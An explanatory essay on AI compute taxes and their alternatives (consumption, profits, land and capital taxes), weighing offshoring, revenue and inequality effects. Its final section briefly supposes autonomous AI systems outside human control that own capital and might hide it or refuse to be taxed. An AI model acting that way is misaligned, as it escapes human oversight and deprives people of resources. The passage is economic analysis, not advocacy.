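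Low-skilled workers gained slightly, while high-skilled workers and business owners lost. AI in the model makes skilled workers more productive, so a smaller stock of AI lowers their pay.

Luduvice and Pinheiro also consider a case where the price of AI halves at the same time as the tax is introduced. Cheaper AI alone raises average welfare by 0.62%, and the tax reduces that gain to 0.40%. Low-skilled workers do better with the tax, gaining 1.05% instead of 0.22%. Luduvice and Pinheiro report that the tax improves average welfare in this case because they compare the result with an economy where neither change happens.

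The tax in the model falls on income from AI capital after depreciation, whereas a compute tax would allow no deduction for costs. The model is therefore better evidence of how investment responds to a lower return than of the effects of a 3% charge on processing.

### Would the computing move abroad?

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, presents the strongest form of the competitiveness objection. It argues that a US tax would send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. It says companies are already looking abroad because of political resistance to data centers at home, which shows that they can move but not how they would respond to a tax.

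Training can move most easily. A training run may last weeks or months, its location doesn't matter to users, and the developer can copy the finished model anywhere. Uses that need an almost instant response, such as controlling a factory robot, have to run close to the customer. But a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in about a tenth of a second, so a chatbot, or an AI agent that works on a task for hours, could run overseas. Rules on where companies may store medical or financial data will sometimes matter more than speed.

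A 3% tax isn't trivial for a company choosing a site. In the earlier example, it costs 9 cents per processor-hour, about what the operator might pay for electricity, and operators will build in distant places to get cheap power. But low taxes aren't decisive. Based on Michel's figures, the model data center would pay about $18 million a year more tax in Santa Clara than in Charlotte, nearly three times the cost of Wyden's tax at 3%, yet Santa Clara is still a major data-center hub. Its customers and network connections also attract operators, so the comparison doesn't measure how much taxes affect siting. Moving abroad also involves political risk and, for advanced chips, US export controls.

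Lautz and his colleagues note that neither Wyden's nor Warner's plan covers data centers outside the United States. One remedy is to tax AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that the AI company adds to the customer's bill. At a 10% rate, the tax would add 10 cents to a $1 bill for tokens. If the company moved its servers from Virginia to Brazil, the tax on its American customers' bills would stay the same.

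This should work well for sales to consumers, and Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. If Congress extended the tax to businesses, the incentive to move abroad would shift from data centers to their customers. An American drug company would pay more for AI than a Swiss rival, so it might buy its tokens through a foreign subsidiary. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest, among other things, an international registry of advanced chips.

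Europe's digital services taxes are also based on where users are, so they are hard to avoid by moving servers. But local sellers and shoppers bore much of the burden.

### Slower adoption and slower invention

A tax could slow the spread of existing AI, the invention of better AI, or both. A low tax would affect adoption much less than falling prices do. Luduvice and Pinheiro calculate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27% a year from 2013 to 2024. If prices kept falling at that rate, a 3% tax passed on fully to buyers would delay their reaching any given price by about five weeks, and a 44% tax would delay it by about 14 months.

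*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) separates the firms that produce AI from those that use it, and argues that users respond slowly to falling prices because they must first reorganize their work. ITIF worries most about small firms, which have less money for AI. A uniform percentage tax would raise every firm's price by the same percentage, but pyramiding would put small firms at a further disadvantage if larger competitors could avoid it by doing the work in-house.

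The effect on invention depends more on what the tax covers. A tax on all processing would make training runs and failed experiments more expensive, long before a developer had anything to sell. Bontadini and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI helps build better and cheaper AI, so a delay at this stage could compound. A tax on consumers' tokens would not raise research costs and would affect invention only by lowering expected sales.

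The two taxes also reward different kinds of progress. Irwin and colleagues describe a developer that finds a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. The compute tax falls by half, while the token tax stays the same. They count this in favor of the token tax, since the work the AI does hasn't changed. But the compute tax gives developers an extra reason to invent more efficient methods.

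If ITIF is right that development would simply move abroad, the United States would lose data centers and research jobs, but American companies could probably still buy access to the resulting models. The tax would also do little to achieve some supporters' goal of slowing AI.

### How much would a low rate raise?

Estimates of hyperscaler spending for 2026 range from $581 billion (Goldman Sachs, cited by Lautz and colleagues) to $700 billion (Finance Committee staff). A 3% tax would raise $17 billion to $21 billion if it didn't change that spending. The higher figure is about $60 per US resident and less than half a percent of federal revenue.

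A tax on data-center receipts would probably raise less at first. Michel's model data center earns 22 cents a year for each dollar invested. At that rate, $700 billion of new data centers would bring in about $154 billion a year, and a 3% tax would raise about $4.6 billion. The tax may raise more than this, because AI equipment wears out faster than buildings and companies need to recover its cost sooner. Revenue would also grow as companies built more data centers. H.R. 10044 would raise about $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI services sold.

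Higher rates run into a conflict that Gordon and Patel describe: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. How severe the conflict is depends on the demand elasticity. The table applies a tax to $700 billion of spending and assumes full pass-through:

| Tax rate | Fall in use, elasticity 1 | Revenue | Fall in use, elasticity 2 | Revenue |
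|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | $20 billion | 6% | $20 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $350 billion | 75% | $175 billion |
| 300% | 75% | $525 billion | 94% | $131 billion |

A 3% tax barely reduces compute use, so the government collects nearly the full amount. If the elasticity of demand is 2, which becomes more plausible as companies find substitutes or move abroad, revenue peaks at a 100% tax rate and then falls. A government might set a higher rate to slow AI, but not to raise money.

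Taxing even a much larger AI industry might not pay for the most ambitious plans. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, giving everyone about $12,000 a year after the price of AI has halved requires an 84% tax on AI capital income and an increase in the consumption tax from about 6% to 28%.

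## Would taxing consumption, profits, land or capital work better?

A government that wants to raise large sums as AI spreads could tax consumption, profits, land or capital in general instead of compute, but each alternative has a different weakness.

| Tax on | What it discourages | Revenue soon? | Who pays | Collection | If wages shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Work | Only after the US sets up a VAT | Consumers, including people living off wealth | Routine in most rich countries | Works while people are the main consumers |
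| Profits above normal | Little, if the government refunds losses | Little from AI developers | Owners who earn rents | Companies can shift profits abroad | Revenue grows with rents |
| Land | Almost nothing | Yes, but not much | Current owners | Land is hard to value apart from buildings | Still works, up to a ceiling |
| Capital income | Saving and investment | Yes | Owners at first, workers later | Capital can move abroad | Revenue grows with capital's share |

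### Consumption

In the earlier example, a 3% tax on the full sales of a data center, a model company and a software firm came to 18.36. A 3% VAT would collect 9 from them. The data center charges 3 of VAT on its sale of 100. The model company charges 6 on its sale of 200 but deducts the 3 it paid, and the software firm charges 9 on its sale of 300 and deducts 6. Each sends 3 to the government, and the total is 3% of the final sale whether three companies do the work or one. A drug company that buys the software recovers the 9, so the tax doesn't make screening molecules by computer more expensive relative to testing them in a laboratory.

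Korinek and Lockwood would make consumption the main tax base once AI has displaced much human labor. People can only spend what they earn or already own, so a permanent 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, since $100 buys $80 of goods in both cases. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. If wages shrink, people who live off their wealth still pay it.

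A wage tax can't do that. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is

maximum revenue = labor's share ÷ (1 + labor supply elasticity × labor's share)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income to under 10% of output when they receive 10% of income.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. At high rates, more people would evade the tax or avoid it by doing things themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. But the change may be less drastic than it sounds. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that most rich countries already have VATs, and that the US income tax exempts so much saving that it resembles a consumption tax for most households.

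A token tax that exempts businesses is a VAT on consumer AI. At 10%, it would add $2 to a $20 chatbot subscription and nothing to the drug company's costs. But a general 10% VAT would collect the same $2 and also tax everything else people buy, so it could raise far more without pushing people from AI toward untaxed alternatives.

The usual objection to consumption taxes is that they are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend most of what they earn. Suppose one household earns $30,000 and spends all of it, while another earns $300,000 and spends half. A 10% VAT costs the first household $3,000, or 10% of its income, and the second $15,000, or 5%. If the government also pays every household $5,000, the poorer one comes out $2,000 ahead and the richer one loses $10,000. Korinek and Lockwood's model includes such equal payments, but they protect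 the poorer household only as long as Congress keeps making them.

Another option, discussed by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, is to build the relief into the tax with a VAT that excludes a moderate amount of consumption. They also note that lawmakers could wait until AI has made some people very rich and still tax most of the money, because its owners won't have spent it yet. A government could also tax each person's annual spending at rates that rise with the amount spent. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, warn that the rich might then put off spending until a later government cut the rates.

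### Profits

A cash-flow tax lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. The company can't deduct interest, and it pays tax on everything the investment later brings in. The example below uses a 25% tax and a normal return of 8%.

| | Normal return only | With rent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investment | 100 | 100 |
| Tax saved by deducting the cost | 25 | 25 |
| Investor's own money | 75 | 75 |
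| Receipts a year later | 108 | 120 |
| Tax on receipts | 27 | 30 |
| Investor keeps | 81 | 90 |
| Return on the investor's money | 8% | 20% |

The government is in effect a partner that puts up a quarter of the money and takes a quarter of the receipts. In the first project it gets back 27, which is its 25 plus the normal return, so the tax costs the investor nothing. In the second project it gets back 30, and the extra 3 is a quarter of the 12 in rent. A 3% tax on receipts, by contrast, would cut the first project's return from 8% to under 5% if the company couldn't raise its prices.

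A profits tax suits an industry with large rents, but AI developers may not pay it for years. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting adjustment explains $94 billion of that loss, which leaves about $10 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter. These figures were prepared for investors, not for a tax return, but a profits tax would probably have raised nothing, while a 3% tax on revenue would have raised about $1 billion.

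However, much of what developers spend is revenue for other companies. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A profits tax can already raise money from those companies. Ramzanali reports that the five received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, far more than the $17 billion to $21 billion that a 3% tax on hyperscaler spending might raise. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of those breaks are deductions that a cash-flow tax would keep.

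Profits are also easy to move. Dynan and colleagues say that companies cut their taxes by choosing where to report income and costs and where to hold intellectual property, and that digital businesses may be especially good at this.

Rent is also hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten startups each invest $100 million. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $1,080 million a year later. The winner looks very profitable, but investors as a group earned only the normal 8%. A 25% cash-flow tax leaves that return untaxed if the government refunds the losers. The government pays out $250 million at the start and collects $270 million a year later, which is the same sum plus 8%. If the losers get no refund, the government keeps about $243 million from a group that earned no rent, and investors will fund fewer startups. Refunding losses would mean sending money to failed AI companies, which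 Congress might find hard to defend.

### Land and other fixed factors

The supply of land doesn't depend on what its owner earns. If a site next to a power line rents for $1 million a year and the government takes $600,000, the owner still does better keeping $400,000 than leaving the site empty. The rent doesn't rise, because the data center's operator was already paying as much as the site was worth to it. In the pass-through formula, a supply elasticity of zero means that customers pay none of the tax. The tax falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces it, because buyers will offer less for the land from then on.

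Korinek and Lockwood list other things in fixed supply that may earn AI-related rents: radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots, rare earth deposits and perhaps unique datasets. But the supply of some of these can grow. Companies can search for more rare earths, and a heavy tax on datasets would discourage people from compiling new ones. Scarce chips and grid connections earn high returns today, but those returns fund new factories and power lines.

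A land tax can raise only a limited amount, because nobody will own land that costs more in tax than it earns. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive no more than about 5% of world income. US taxes come to about 25% of output, so if the American share is similar, taxing away all of this income would replace at most about a fifth of them. In practice the government would get less, because assessors struggle to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. A land tax is therefore a good way to raise a modest sum. It would also leave servers untaxed, unlike an ordinary property tax on a data center.

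### Capital

In the 1980s, the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each concluded that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. One reason is that the tax compounds. If savings earn 8% and the government takes a quarter of that, $100 grows to $179 in ten years instead of $216. This is like a 21% sales tax on whatever the saver buys then, and over 40 years the equivalent sales tax rises to 111%.

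Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, replacing a capital income tax with a higher consumption tax can make some people better off and nobody worse off. They assume that nobody has trouble borrowing, that differences in people's earning power stay the same over time, and that the government can raise the consumption tax as far as it needs to. If it can't, a small capital tax is worth having because it reduces inequality and barely slows growth. Weinzierl argues that taxing owners may also help the public accept the economic system as legitimate, which he thinks could matter more than the lost investment.

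Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Building more machines raises wages today because the machines need workers, but it would no longer do so once robots could do all the work. Rich people also save more and can get higher returns, so their share of wealth would keep growing.

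They acknowledge that the tax would harm growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on saving, and that capital would move between countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts putting all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after roughly a decade. At a 100% return, this would take a year at most.

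Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers would end up paying. If savers require a 4% return after tax and the government takes half the return, investors will stop building machines until machines earn 8% before tax. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. A global tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but it couldn't make people save. Albrecht also doubts that labor's share of income will ever reach zero. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, the next machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

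Albrecht's argument is strong while people still earn wages, but much weaker in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where there are no wages left to cut. His other point, that governments could still tax consumption or land, applies even there. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, is more efficient. But it would not stop a few people from ending up with nearly all the capital, and Trammell and Patel worry about the power those people would have. The choice depends partly on whether the aim is to share income or ownership.

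### Does the tax code already favor machines?

Supporters of AI taxes often argue that the government undertaxes machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of labor income, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best rates would be 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital. Switching to those rates would raise employment by about 4%, but the overall benefit would be small, equal to 0.38% of consumption.

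They depart from Chamley and Judd by assuming that the government balances its budget and that the supply of capital responds only modestly to its return. They also assume that problems in the labor market already keep employment too low.

If the government can't set the best tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing the use of machines for tasks where people have an advantage. At a rate of 10.15%, firms would automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. They would combine this with a lower tax on other capital. A general compute tax doesn't fit this advice well, because it also falls on tasks where machines are clearly better.

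Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, objected to several of these assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed a capital supply elasticity of 0.65, while an earlier study of investment tax breaks found 6 to 14. If supply were that responsive, the optimal tax on capital would be much lower. Zwick also pointed out that bonus depreciation gives companies their deductions sooner but not larger ones, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. He expected companies to find ways to avoid an automation tax, since consultants already help them relabel parts of buildings to qualify for faster deductions.

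In the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu denies that the tax code favors automation. He argues that companies have always deducted wages in full but used to spread deductions for equipment over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave short-lived equipment the same treatment as wages, while most long-lived assets still get slower deductions. ITIF (2020) also disputed claims that the government taxes machinery too lightly.

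Muresianu is right about deductions, but wages are also subject to payroll and income tax. Dynan and colleagues cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that new equipment will be taxed at around 6% over the coming decade, and new commercial buildings at around 21%. Labor is therefore still taxed more heavily than equipment after the 2025 law.

The gap is not necessarily a mistake, since a cash-flow tax would deliberately leave the normal return on equipment untaxed. But it would also end the deduction for interest, which the United States still allows. Korinek and Lockwood warn that combining fast write-offs with interest deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Limiting that combination would address the clearest case of favoritism without a special tax on AI.

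### What AI could do to the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues looked at how AI might affect federal debt over 30 years if tax and spending laws stayed the same. Without extra growth from AI, debt would rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP) to 175%.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
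| More inequality | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Large, permanent job losses | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the two before it, but debt is no lower because the government taxes capital income more lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 15% on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% on the richest fifth's income in general. If that fifth received the extra income as a mix of wages and returns on capital, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

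This supports the worry that AI could shift income to where the government collects less tax. But none of the scenarios makes the budget worse than it would have been without the extra growth, so they don't support an urgent tax on compute. The improvement may be temporary, though, because in the first scenario 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and Congress may decide to spend more.

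Governments could also own shares in AI companies, perhaps through a public investment fund. Korinek and Lockwood favor this approach because it raises revenue without discouraging investment. Dynan and colleagues add that a company that avoids tax has more left for its shareholders, including the public, but they warn that officials might use the shares to interfere in business.

### When AI systems own the capital

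A consumption tax only raises money if somebody eventually consumes. If autonomous AI systems owned data centers and spent everything they earned on building more, a VAT would refund the tax on each equipment purchase, and there would be no final sale to a person to tax. Today's hyperscalers also reinvest heavily, but they do it to sell services that people will eventually pay for, directly or indirectly.

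In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage of AI progress, a tax on capital becomes the government's main source of revenue. They model an AI system that owns all the capital and uses some of the output for its own purposes. The government taxes the rest, and people live on the revenue. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

The best rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, this year counts as 1, next year as 0.96, the year after as 0.96 × 0.96, and so on forever. These weights add up to 25. In the model, each year should get a share of the wealth equal to its share of the total weight, so this year gets 1/25, or 4%. People face the same choice next year, so they take 4% of the wealth available then.

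The growth rate doesn't affect the result of this calculation because Korinek and Lockwood assume that two effects cancel exactly. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they need the money less. If people care more about having a steady income than this assumes, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11%.

The 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not just its income. If $100 of capital has grown to $120, the tax is $4.80, or 24% of the gain. The model assumes that returns never diminish as capital grows, that the AI system doesn't change its spending in response to the tax, and that it can't hide its capital or refuse to pay. Weinzierl questions the last assumption, asking why an AI system outside human control would let people tax it. He thinks that if people were still in control, there would be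 so much wealth that discouraging some investment would hardly matter.

Compute would probably be such a system's main asset, so the government could collect the money by taxing ownership of compute. The objection to taxing business inputs would then be much weaker, because the government would be trying to take a share of output that no consumer ever buys. H.R. 10044 isn't designed for that situation, because its tax rate rises with unemployment, which could become very high while people were still the main consumers.
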